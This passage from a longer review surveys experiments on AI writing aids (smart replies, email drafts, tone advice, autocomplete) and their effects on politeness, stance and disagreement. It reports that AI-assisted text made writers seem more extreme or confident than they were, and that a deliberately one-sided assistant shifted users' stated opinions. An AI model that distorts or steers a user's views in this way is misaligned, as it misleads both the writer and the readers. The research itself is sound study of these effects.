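News articles were the exception. Accuracy barely changed for them, because each journalist covered a particular subject and could be identified by it. People reading a message from a friend or colleague have similar clues, as well as the sender's name. The study suggests that they would have less to go on when judging whether a message sounds like that person, but it doesn't show that they would fail to recognise who wrote it.

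### Difficult emails at work

In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied messages much closer to Ruth's refusal. They built HR Simulator, a game in which the player works in human resources and has to write awkward emails. In one scenario, a new engineer, Sam, asks for a private office. Company policy reserves those for managers, so the player has to refuse without dampening Sam's enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o played the recipients and decided whether each email succeeded.

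The researchers compared more than 600 emails written by people and by models, using another model to rate their empathy and formality. Human ratings agreed well with the model's. The models nearly always wrote formal, empathetic emails, while people's emails varied much more and included some that were curt or irritated. When a model rewrote a person's email, it moved the email towards the models' usual style, and the emails furthest from that style changed the most.

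People passed 23.5% of the time on their own. The best two models passed 48% and 54% of the time, and weaker models did about as well as people. Some of the best results came from models rewriting human emails. In Sam's scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each passed about 40% of the time when they wrote alone, and nearly always when they rewrote a person's email.

To pass, an email had to convince Sam that he could not have the office, so one that hid the refusal should have failed. The rewrites here therefore probably changed the tone but kept the refusal. This is some evidence that AI can help people say no, although the task required them to.

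The pass rates are a poor guide to how a real Sam would feel. The judge was a language model, and it was instructed that what Sam "actually thinks should matter less". The advantage of rewriting was less clear with some other judges. Models also disagreed about what counted as tactful. Smaller ones favoured emails that reminded Sam of his higher salary, while larger ones marked those emails down and the researchers considered them passive-aggressive.

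Bluntness was harder for a model to produce. Nguyen and colleagues asked a Qwen model to rewrite AI-written emails with as little empathy and formality as possible. It failed until they gave it examples of blunt emails written by people. Most office emails don't need to be blunt, but the researchers point out that a customer complaining to an unresponsive company may need strong words to get a response.

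## Experiments on politeness and warmth in AI-assisted conversation

Rewriting studies leave out the sender, who can reject, edit or ignore a suggestion, but experiments on writers include that choice. Researchers give AI help to some people at random, or to the same people for some of their messages, and measure the tone of what they send. In some experiments, a live partner replies and forms an opinion of the sender. In others, the recipient is an imaginary boss or shop, so writers risk nothing by sending a message they would never send in real life.

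### Smart replies between strangers

Smart replies were the first AI-written messages that people sent in large numbers. By 2017 they made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail, according to a Google figure cited in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), which reports two randomized experiments on live chats.

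In the first experiment, the researchers paired 438 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each pair had to agree on the three best changes Mechanical Turk could make to its handling of unfairly rejected work. The chat app randomly assigned each person, independently of their partner, to have Google's smart replies or not. Participants didn't know whether their partner had smart replies, or which incoming messages were smart replies. The conversations averaged 21 messages, and about one message in seven was a smart reply.

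People who had smart replies sent 10.2% more messages a minute, and their messages were slightly more positive. Software scored the messages from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and the average rose by 0.026, which was barely statistically significant. When the researchers scored only the messages that people had typed themselves, the rise was 0.019 and no longer significant, so they concluded that smart replies change the tone of a chat only when people send them. But 0.019 is nearly three-quarters of 0.026, so the result fits a small effect on people's own typing at least as well as it fits no effect.

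The first experiment also suggested that warmth spreads between partners. When a person's partner used more smart replies, that person's messages became more positive, including the ones they typed. The person could not know that software had written some of the friendly messages they were answering.

In the second experiment, 291 new pairs discussed a policy issue. Both members of a pair had Google's smart replies, only positive ones (such as "I can't agree more"), only negative ones (such as "No you are not"), or none. Conversations with negative replies were about a third of a standard deviation less positive than those with positive or Google replies. Conversations with Google's replies were about as positive as those with the positive set, but not detectably more positive than those with no smart replies, perhaps because strangers working on a shared task are fairly pleasant anyway.

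Once the researchers removed the smart replies from these conversations, the four groups hardly differed. This is better evidence that people's own typing stayed the same, because the replies on offer ranged from hostile to friendly. It also casts some doubt on the idea that warmth spreads between partners. If it did, typed messages should have been friendlier in chats with friendly replies on both sides than in chats with hostile ones.

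An earlier laboratory study by Hannah Mieczkowski and colleagues, published in 2021, found the same difference between typed and suggested words. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) describes how thirty-five pairs of strangers did a matching task by text message. One person in each pair, the director, told the other how to order ten complex shapes. In half of the pairs, the director had to use Google's smart replies. Those directors sent more positive messages overall, but the words they typed themselves were no more positive than those of directors without smart replies. The pairs did the task equally well either way. With only 17 or 18 pairs in each group, the study could easily have missed a small change in the tone of the typed words.

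In the talk *My AI must have been broken*, Naaman, who co-wrote both studies, presents them as confirming a "positivity shift". The messages directors sent in the matching task support this, but the second Hohenstein experiment supports it less well, because Google's replies beat only the deliberately negative ones.

### Actual use and suspected use

After chatting in the first experiment, participants rated how cooperative, warm and dominant their partner had been. They also read a definition of smart replies and guessed how often their partner had used them. Actual use and guessed use were related to the ratings in opposite directions.

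Hohenstein and colleagues estimated the effect of smart replies using only the variation in use that came from random assignment. Comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading, because people who tap a lot may also be friendlier or in more of a hurry. They estimated that ten more smart replies in every hundred messages raised a sender's warmth rating by about 2.2 points on a scale from roughly −14 to 14, though the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 points. Cooperation ratings also rose, and dominance ratings did not change.

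By contrast, the more smart replies people thought their partner had used, the less cooperative and warm, and the more dominant, they rated that partner, regardless of the partner's actual use. Their guesses were poor, correlating with actual use at only 0.22, so actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in the guesses. Someone who typed every word could therefore be rated less favorably because their partner suspected otherwise, while someone who used several smart replies could benefit from them unnoticed.

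The evidence for the benefit of actual use is stronger because it comes from random assignment, while the link between suspicion and dislike is only a correlation. Suspicion may have made people like their partner less, or they may have found their partner curt or unhelpful first and then blamed software. Deciding between these explanations requires an experiment that changes what people believe about the sender while keeping the messages the same.

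The benefit may also be specific to this setting. In an earlier version of the paper, Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021) warn that anonymous workers chatting once, on a computer, about a contrived task may not behave like friends or co-workers, and that email may work differently. The published analysis also leaves out six pairs in which more than three-quarters of the messages were smart replies, so the findings describe people who wrote most of the conversation themselves and occasionally used a smart reply such as "Sounds good."

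### Whole drafts and the level of politeness

Generative tools offer far more text than a smart reply, and the text can be blunt or elaborately polite. In three recent experiments, researchers studied what writers do with it. Participants in all three wrote what the researchers assigned, so their writing had no real consequences for them.

In *Exploring How AI-Suggested Politeness Strategies Influence Email Writing and Social Perception* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, 52 people wrote emails with AI suggestions that used different politeness strategies. Writers tended to adopt the strategy in the suggestions. Non-native English speakers followed the suggestions more than native speakers did, partly because they relied on the AI more.

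After seeing more deferential suggestions, writers also tended to think of the recipient as more distant. In Brown and Levinson's theory, writers use their existing sense of distance to decide how polite to be. Here the wording also affected the sense of distance. If Ruth's assistant keeps drafting very formal emails to Martin, she might start to feel that their relationship is formal, and write more formally to him when she has no help. That second step is a guess, but it would mean that excess politeness leads to more of it.

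The clearest numbers come from Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They analysed emails from 175 full-time employees, 86 in Japan and 89 in the United States. Each employee wrote three emails in their own language to an imagined boss of several years, one asking for a favour, one disagreeing with a decision and one refusing a task. Everyone wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could click a button for an AI draft, which was direct for one email and deferential for the other, and then edit it or write their own. The researchers counted apologies, polite forms such as "would it be possible to", hedges and similar markers per 100 words, and compared each assisted email with the writer's unaided one.

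| Writers | Draft | Change in markers per 100 words | Share of the email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Deferential | +0.23 | 90% |
| Japanese | Direct | −3.70 | 87% |
| American | Deferential | +4.90 | 94% |
| American | Direct | −0.53 | 95% |

The same AI drafting button made people's emails more or less polite, depending on the style of the draft it supplied. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more politeness markers than the American ones, so a draft changed an email a lot only when it followed the other country's usual style.

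In the example emails, one American who wrote unaided told the boss, "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes." Another, who started from the deferential draft, apologised for the inconvenience and asked, "would it be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change?" Both disagree with the boss, but the second email takes a weaker stance as well as a softer tone.

Sakai and colleagues write that viewing and editing a draft changed people's own writing, but their data support only the narrower claim that when 94% of an email comes from a draft, its score will be close to the draft's, whatever the writer would have typed. In their statistical model, two people whose unaided emails differed by ten markers per 100 words would differ by only about 0.7 after starting from the same draft. Some of that convergence is noise, because one short email is a rough guide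 to anyone's style. Still, it resembles what Chen and Chen found with polishing, where messages that started far apart ended up nearly alike.

Other features of the design probably made the shifts larger than they would be in an office. The researchers chose the pairs of drafts that differed most in style. In ordinary use, the mismatch for Japanese writers would probably be smaller, since all three models the researchers tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese. The analysis also covers only people who asked for both drafts, which 96.6% of the Japanese participants did but only 64% of the Americans. One American who never asked for a draft explained that writing alone "feels more genuine".

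An autocomplete tool suggests only the next few words, leaving more of the writing to the user. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested one with 60 Indian and 58 American participants, who wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey whenever they paused, and the rest had none.

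Indian participants who had AI writing suggestions wrote more like Americans than Indian participants who didn't. The influence went beyond choice of topic, since they also described their own food and festivals more as a Western visitor might. Sakai and colleagues report that Indian participants in this experiment accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, so a tool can shift a group's style even when people turn down most of what it offers. But only one of the four tasks was a message to another person, and the study mainly measured how similar the writing was to American writing, so it is better evidence that the suggestions made people's writing more alike than that they made it warmer.

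### Advice about tone

Some assistants tell writers how a message sounds and leave the rewriting to them. Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, tested such assistants in two experiments with 763 and 769 native English speakers in the UK. Participants imagined haggling with a bicycle repair shop over price, warranty and delivery time, and wrote one sentence telling the shop how they felt about its offers so far. An assistant then advised them either to sound friendlier to make a good impression or to sound more assertive to get a better offer.

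For half of the participants, a small AI model classified the tone of their sentence and recommended the opposite one. For some of them, it also highlighted the word that contributed most to the current tone. The other participants got the same kinds of advice, chosen at random regardless of what they had written. In the first experiment, 57% of writers revised after tailored advice, compared with 36% after random advice. In the second, the figures were 58% and 40%. Highlighting a word made no consistent difference. The researchers had expected people to prefer advice to sound friendly, but in the second experiment writers revised more often when the assistant told them to sound assertive.

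In a third experiment, 408 other people rated a sample of the messages from the shop's point of view, without knowing an assistant had been involved. Each saw messages from different writers, so no one compared a message with its revision. The table gives their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, for messages whose writers had received tailored advice and acted on it.

| Advice | What readers rated | Original | Revised |
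|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly | Satisfied, happy, friendly | 3.82 | 4.66 |
| Sound friendly | "I would enjoy working with this customer" | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Sound assertive | Irritated, angry, assertive | 3.73 | 4.17 |
| Sound assertive | "I would make concessions" | 5.20 | 4.71 |

Readers formed a better impression of people who sent friendlier messages, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Assertive messages made readers less willing to make concessions, the opposite of what the assistant had promised. Random advice changed the friendly messages about as much as tailored advice did, and it made the assertive ones sound even more negative. Tailoring the advice mainly made more writers willing to revise.

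The total effect depends largely on whether writers choose to revise. About 55% of those who got tailored advice to be friendly did so, and their messages gained an average of 0.84 points in friendliness. If the other messages stayed the same, the average gain across everyone who got the advice was a little under half a point. Requiring everyone to revise might not double that gain, because the people who revised may have been the ones who saw something to improve.

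The experiment also raises a problem of sincerity. Participants were asked to say how they felt about the shop's offers, then received tailored advice to sound the opposite way. More than half changed their sentence, though the offers had not changed. A real shop, with money at stake, might also react differently from people rating imaginary customers.

### AI tools in a group discussion

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) returned to live conversation, with larger groups. They recruited 680 people chosen to represent the US population and put them in groups of five on a site resembling Reddit. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Some groups had no AI help. The others had one of four tools based on GPT-4o:

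- a chat assistant beside the discussion
- ideas for starting a conversation
- feedback on a draft comment
- three ready-made replies, of which one agreed with the comment above, one was neutral and one disagreed

Readers could react to comments with emojis, a rough measure of how warmly the group received them. Groups with any of the four tools gave more "dislike" reactions than groups without AI, and groups with ready-made replies also gave more "love" reactions. All four tools made comments longer, from about 19 words without AI to about 29 with the chat assistant.

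Participants also rated the replies they received to their comments. In the AI groups, except those with ready-made replies, these ratings were lower than in the groups without AI. This suggests that a tool can make a conversation worse even for people who ignore it, since they still read what it helped others write. So the friendlier language found in the smart-reply studies doesn't guarantee a friendlier reception, at least when the recipient wants something worth replying to.

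The ready-made replies differed in stance as well as tone. People chose the agreeing reply 48.6% of the time and the disagreeing one 21.4%, where random choice would give a third each. They chose agreement more often on universal basic income (51.3%) than on cats and dogs (43.3%), which is consistent with a wish to avoid conflict on political questions. These figures don't show that the tool made people agree more, because there is no matching count of how often people agreed without it.

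The feedback tool most resembled the advice in the bicycle experiments, because it left writers to revise their own comments. After reading the feedback, people left their comment unchanged 41.7% of the time in the discussion of cats and dogs, but they were more willing to act on it for the other topics. Among people who used the tool, 42.5% felt that others in their group shared their values, compared with 33.9% without AI. But they too gave lower ratings to the replies they received, so the tool's effects on the discussion were mixed.

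As in the smart-reply chats, participants often suspected others of using AI. In the groups that had a tool, they thought 38% to 44% of the others were using AI, compared with 13.8% in the groups that had none. People who have a tool can easily assume that others are using it, which may explain much of the difference.

### Whether the writer's own words change

How much a tool affects a writer's own language seems to depend on how much writing it leaves to them. Smart replies and full drafts change the tone of a message mostly by putting the AI's words into it. The two smart-reply experiments that compared typed and tapped messages most directly found no reliable change in what people typed. In the email experiment, writers kept nearly all of the draft, including its polite wording, and wrote very little themselves. A similar process could explain why readers found AI-assisted writers friendlier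 in the study by Röttger and colleagues.

Advice changes the writer's own words, because acting on it means rewriting. Strangers found the revised messages to the bicycle shop friendlier or more irritated, although the assistant had written none of the words. People who used the chat assistant in the group discussions also did most of the writing themselves. Only 13% to 16% of their comments shared any text with its answers, yet their comments were much longer than those of people without it. Autocomplete falls between a draft and advice. A writer who accepts half a sentence has to finish it, and the accepted half limits how it can end. This may be how suggestions pulled Indian writers towards an American style even though the writers rejected three-quarters of them.

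None of these experiments measured whether a change in tone lasts after people stop using AI. Sakai and colleagues had people write their unaided email first, so they could not observe whether a deferential draft made the next unaided one more deferential. Agarwal and colleagues compared separate groups, one with AI and one without. The Waterloo result gives the best reason to expect some lasting effect, because a writer who has come to see a colleague as more distant could keep that view when writing alone. A test would need to give people an assistant for several weeks, take it away, and compare their emails to the same colleagues from before and after.

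## Experiments on stated opinions and disagreement

To test whether AI help changes the opinions people put their names to, researchers compare the opinion readers take from a text with the one its writer holds, or with the one the same person conveys when writing alone. Experiments on tone can't show this, because a person can write in a friendlier tone without changing their position. In the largest experiments that make these comparisons, AI help made people seem more certain and more extreme. In a smaller one, people who let a model write much of an essay more often took no side. The effect probably depends largely on whether writers tell the model what they think before it starts writing.

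### Firmer opinions in a friendlier tone

Röttger and colleagues ran five studies. In the main one, 1,501 British adults wrote about political questions. Across all five, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs with and without AI help, and 11,091 others rated the paragraphs blind. Another 8,798 readers took part in tests of trust and persuasion.

Each writer in the main study received three propositions from a pool of 100, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of these inputs. The researchers told writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then asked which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

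Writers edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were tiny. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, with no preference in the rest. Saving effort can't explain the preference for the AI's version, because everyone had already written their own paragraph. When writers chose the AI's version, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

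About ten readers then rated each paragraph on 29 questions about the writer's opinion, emotions, personality and background, and the quality of the writing. The researchers left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, since few people would send those. The table shows some of the average differences between the AI-assisted paragraphs and the same writers' unaided ones.

| Aspect | How the writer or text seemed to readers | Change with AI help (points out of 100) |
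|---|---|---|
| Stance | Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Stance | Confident | +7.8 |
| Stance | Open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Tone | Friendly | +4.5 |
| Tone | Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Tone | Angry | −3.7 |
| Quality | Clear | +9.5 |
| Quality | Informative | +23.4 |

People sounded warmer and calmer, but their opinions sounded firmer and more extreme, meaning further from the middle in either direction. On average, mild supporters of a proposition seemed more supportive and mild opponents seemed more opposed. All three models shifted readers' impressions the same way on nearly every question.

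A shift of 4.5 points is small for any one message, but the effect on differences between people may matter more. The tenth of writers who seemed least sure in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points of apparent confidence from AI help, while those who already seemed very sure gained fewer than three. Some of that gap is probably noise, because a paragraph that scored low by chance will tend to score higher in any second version. But the spread of confidence ratings also narrowed, from a standard deviation of 24.1 points to 20.5, so readers had less information for telling hesitant writers from certain ones.

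When the researchers compared readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves, they found that AI help had made the impressions less accurate. Yet the writers often seemed to think the AI's version was justified because many people hold firm views and express them badly. Writers know what they meant, so they may not easily notice that a paragraph they agree with will strike a stranger as more strident than they are.

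### Warnings, instructions and filtering

Writers did not want AI to make their political stance seem more extreme. They rated the acceptability of this at 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for AI making their writing clearer. Yet they kept approving paragraphs that did both.

To test whether writers were unaware of how AI changes their text, Röttger and colleagues gave 669 new writers the same task and showed some of them a pop-up, once before they could edit the AI's text and again before they chose a version. Depending on the group, the pop-up warned of unwelcome distortions ("AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), mentioned welcome ones such as clarity, or listed both. None of the pop-ups reliably changed how often people edited or how often they preferred the AI's version.

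The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems too strong, because writers can't tell from a general warning whether a particular paragraph is overstated, or where. In the bicycle-shop experiments on tone, people revised more often when the advice fitted what they had written. A warning that pointed to a particular sentence might work better, but nobody tried one here.

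Another 769 writers took part in a test of two changes to the AI itself. The models always worked from bullet points, the input that had exaggerated people's views most in the main study. Without either change, AI help made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With an added 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model not to distort the writer's stance, the figure was 6.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

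The other change, which the researchers call reranking, worked much better. They used the ratings from the main study to train two predictive models. One predicts how readers will place an AI-written paragraph on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). The other works from the writer's bullet points and predicts where readers would have placed the paragraph that person would have written alone. The assistant drafts ten versions and sends the writer the one with the smallest penalty:

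penalty = weight × |gap|, where gap = (draft's distance from 50) − (writer's predicted distance from 50)

Each draft's penalty is the gap between its score and the writer's, multiplied by a weight. The weight is 0.688 when the draft is more extreme than the writer and 0.448 when it is milder, because more writers objected to exaggeration than to understatement. For example, if the writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points above the middle, drafts predicted to score 85, 76 and 63 have gaps of +15, +6 and −7 and penalties of 10.3, 4.1 and 3.1. The assistant picks the draft at 63 because it has the lowest penalty, although the one at 76 is slightly closer to the writer.

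Reranking cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. It also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's version to their own, from 58.9% to 48.8% of cases. Writers liked appearing more confident, clear and knowledgeable, and the chosen drafts increased these qualities less. Readers' ratings of how extreme and how confident a writer seems correlate at 0.60, so filtering out apparent extremity also removes some apparent confidence.

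Röttger and colleagues infer that AI companies have little incentive to fix the problem. Halving the exaggeration lowers preference by about ten points in their figures. A developer could accept that loss, but one competing for users probably wouldn't.

### Trust and persuasion

To see whether these impressions affect what readers do, the researchers had 802 people play a trust game. In each of four rounds, a reader decided how much of 20p to give to a paragraph's author. Readers believed the author would receive three times that sum and could send some back, so giving more meant trusting the author more. On average, readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more than unassisted ones.

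In the persuasion test, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human ones did.

AI-assisted writers' advantages in trust and persuasion were larger where AI help had distorted readers' impressions of them more. In pairs of paragraphs with little distortion, they received only 0.58p extra and were no more persuasive. In pairs with a lot of distortion, they received 2.49p extra and were 2.87 points more persuasive. The researchers therefore attribute the extra trust and persuasion to distortion rather than to AI help as such.

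Readers may instead have trusted the better-written text, whether or not it exaggerated anyone's opinion, and the design doesn't rule this out. The measure of distortion averaged changes across all 20 of the 100-point scales, including clarity and informativeness, and AI help changed impressions most when the person's own writing was weak. Many of the high-distortion pairs therefore probably consisted of a good AI paragraph and a poor human one.

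### Essays that take no side

Abdulhai and colleagues got a quite different result in an experiment on essays. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to answer "Does money lead to happiness?" Of these, 45 wrote alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

People who used the model heavily wrote neutral essays 68.9% more often than people who wrote alone. This is a relative difference, so if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone.

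The study's weak point is that the researchers randomly decided who could use the model, but people then decided how much to use it. Of the 55 who could use it, 28 generated under 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay, which leaves 27 heavy users. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more inclined to let the model write for them, in which case they might have written neutral essays anyway.

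Comparing everyone who had access to AI with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, because people were assigned to those groups at random. If the light users took sides about as often as people without AI, neutral essays would be only about 34% more common in the whole group with access than in the group without it (27/55 of 68.9%). That difference would be hard to detect among 100 people. The finding is therefore suggestive, but much less secure than the one by Röttger and colleagues, who compared each writer's AI-assisted paragraph with the same person's own.

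### Why AI help exaggerates some views and mutes others

The most likely reason for the difference is how much information the model had about the writer's views. In the political study, everyone had rated their agreement, listed reasons and written a paragraph before seeing any AI text. The model always received one of these, so it could argue for the writer's position, and it did so more fully than the writer had. Someone writing about money and happiness could give the model only the question, and without a position to argue for, a model can easily answer "it depends".

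Other evidence fits this account. The exaggeration was greatest when the model worked from bullet points, which mostly list reasons for one side. In the *Stance Drift* tests, moderate views also tended to come across as strong ones.

The tasks also differed. A proposition about compulsory vaccination is easy to answer with a yes or no, and a paragraph of 100 to 150 words leaves little room for the other side. An essay on whether money leads to happiness has room to develop a reasonable middle answer.

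The measures also differed. Human readers placed the political writers on a continuous scale, while a language model sorted the essays into three categories. The essay study would count an essay that firmly concludes "money helps, but only up to a point" as neutral, yet readers might find its author more confident than someone who wrote a rambling defence of wealth. Average extremity can also rise even when some writers move towards the middle.

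The choice of model probably matters less, since Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT behaved alike in the political study. But nobody tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of that ChatGPT model, on the political task, so its effect there is unknown.

A direct test would ask everyone the same question and randomly assign some people to state a view before the AI writes. If the account is right, someone who types "tell him I'm not keen on the plan" may send a stronger objection than they feel, while the prompt "write a reply about the plan" may produce a message with no objection at all.

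### Assistants with an opinion of their own

A model can also introduce a view that the writer never gave it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A separate group of 500 judges read the posts. The assistant's slant affected the opinions in people's posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

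That second effect complicates the idea of candor. A writer whose view has moved towards the assistant's can send the post sincerely, because it matches what they now believe. Comparing the text with the writer's beliefs after writing would miss the assistant's influence, so a study needs to record people's views beforehand or have a comparison group without AI.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the earlier experiment and interviewed 19 new people who wrote with the same kind of assistant, replaying a recording of each person's session during the interview. The GPT-3 assistant suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds.

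The interviews suggest that the AI interrupted people's thinking. People usually stopped typing to think, and the AI suggested a sentence before they had thought of their own. They then judged that sentence instead of working out what they wanted to say. Many accepted anything they didn't disagree with. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another would have given a different reason why social media is harmful than the one suggested. A writer can therefore agree with every sentence in a post that still differs from what they would have said on their own.

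The same pattern appears in the session logs on a larger scale. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished posts. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic nearly quadrupled the odds that a person wrote about it. If 20% of people would have raised a topic without a suggestion, about 50% would raise it after seeing one. When Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65, which would take the same 20% to about 29%.

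Some of that link must come from writers influencing the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about addiction would see more suggestions about it. Random assignment deals with part of this problem because the two groups differed only in which assistant they got. Writers with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about bullying and loneliness.

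Writers rarely felt influenced. They could reject or change any suggestion, and several pointed to the ones they had rejected as proof of their independence. One said, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance", and was comfortable with the change. Others resisted, including two who disliked suggestions so much that they argued against them. This made their posts more opposed to the assistant's view, but the suggestions still determined the topic.

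The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, so the effects are probably larger than those an ordinary email tool would cause. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that ordinary models also lean to one side when they polish posts.

### Tools built to help people disagree

Some researchers have tried to use AI to help people express disagreement better without changing their positions. In the best-known attempt, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had each pair discuss it online. The experiment ran in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In some pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant. At every other turn, it intercepted that person's message and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view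 was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send any of these, edit one, or send the original.

People accepted the assistant's rewordings about two-thirds of the time. Participants in the assisted conversations reported better discussions and more willingness to respect political opponents, and these gains were clearest for the partners of people who had the assistant. Participants' views on guns did not shift detectably.

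Argyle and colleagues say that the assistant changed the tone of messages without changing their content, because the rewordings covered the same topics as the originals, such as background checks and school safety. But a message can keep its topic while disagreeing less firmly, and the accepted rewordings contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the messages they replaced. The researchers did not measure how strongly each message disagreed, so some of the partner's improved experience may have come from talking to someone who disagreed less strongly.

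D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied intellectual humility, which means acknowledging the limits of what one knows, in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*. They count a comment as humble if, for example, it presents a view as personal opinion, engages respectfully with another view, or asks a real question. They count condescension, absolute claims and "us against them" language as arrogant.

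In one experiment, participants replied to posts that opposed their own position on abortion, climate change or immigration, and AI characters replied to the participants. For about half of the participants, GPT-4.1 checked whether each comment was humble before it appeared. If it was not, the writer received suggestions for making it humble and could accept them or post the original. The analysis covers 355 people.

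Feedback made the comments humbler by about 0.25 on a scale from −1 (arrogant) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (humble), equivalent to one in four neutral comments becoming humble. People who received feedback wrote as many comments as those who did not, and their ratings of their own humility did not change.

The size of the effect deserves some caution because GPT-4.1 flagged the comments, wrote the suggestions and scored the outcome. A pasted suggestion would probably score as humble even if a human reader disagreed. The experiment also can't show whether people kept their position. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that humility is compatible with a critical message, which is true of a comment that adds "in my view" or asks for evidence. But one of their examples of humility is "I don't like it, but as a negotiating tactic it can be effective", which gives the other side a point. That is candid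 if the writer has reconsidered, but someone who accepts the sentence because a tool recommended it may be conceding something they don't believe.

In the third experiment, reported in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) asked 550 social media users to write replies disagreeing with two posts that were sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers had screened out people who thought vaccines' risks outweighed their benefits, so most participants were probably defending a view they held. Some participants wrote alone, some had help from Google's Gemini while drafting, through ready-made buttons or an open chat, and others had its help only after writing their own draft.

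Participants rated their own replies from 1 to 7.

| How people wrote | Effective | In my authentic tone | My authentic thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| Drafting with buttons | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Drafting with open chat | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| Rewriting their own draft | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |

All three kinds of help made people feel that their reply was more effective but sounded less like them. Only the open chat clearly reduced their sense that the reply contained their own thoughts. This fits the idea that people keep their stance better when they decide what to say before the AI writes, although the open chat differed only slightly from the other tools.

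Li and colleagues also compared drafts with final versions among people who rewrote their replies. The replies became longer and more complex and contained more factual claims, but they mostly kept the kind of argument the person had started with. The writers gave all the ratings, and the researchers didn't ask vaccine sceptics what they thought of the replies. They dropped 31 people who had access to AI and didn't use it, which slightly weakens the random comparison, since people who avoid AI may care more about sounding like themselves.

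### Disagreement with a particular person

Very few experiments measure disagreement that one person addresses to another. The political paragraphs were addressed to an unspecified "someone", and the essays to nobody. The vaccine replies answered anonymous posts, and the people learning humility knew they were arguing with bots. In the studies of workplace email, the objections went to an imaginary boss and the refusals to a language model playing a colleague. Participants did deal with real people in the work of Argyle and colleagues and in the group discussions of Møller and colleagues, but they were strangers who would never meet again. No one in these experiments had to object to a friend, a relative or a manager whose reaction would matter the next day.

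The designs also provide little evidence on whether AI help gets people to speak up. Argyle and colleagues chose pairs who already disagreed, and D'Alonzo and colleagues required at least two comments on each opposing post, so neither team could observe people who read a message, disagree and write nothing.

The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who asked participants after the task how willing they would be to post their reply in public. People who had used AI were no more willing than people who had written alone. The researchers still think AI could encourage people to speak up, because AI help made replies seem more effective, and people who thought their reply was effective were more willing to post it. But the link between feeling effective and wanting to post is only a correlation, and people who were keen to post may have rated their replies generously. If AI strongly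 encouraged people in this way, the groups with AI help should have been more willing to post.

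## Experiments in which recipients are told that AI helped

In the experiments described so far, writers could keep quiet about their AI help. Other experiments test what happens when the recipient knows about it. Researchers usually show two groups the same message and give only one group an AI label, a statement from the experimenter, not the sender, that AI helped. Because the wording is identical, any difference in how the groups judge the sender comes from the label. These experiments mostly find that a label makes the sender of a kind message seem less sincere or less caring. The reason is less clear, and the possible explanations lead to different predictions about unkind messages.

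### Apologies at work and messages from friends

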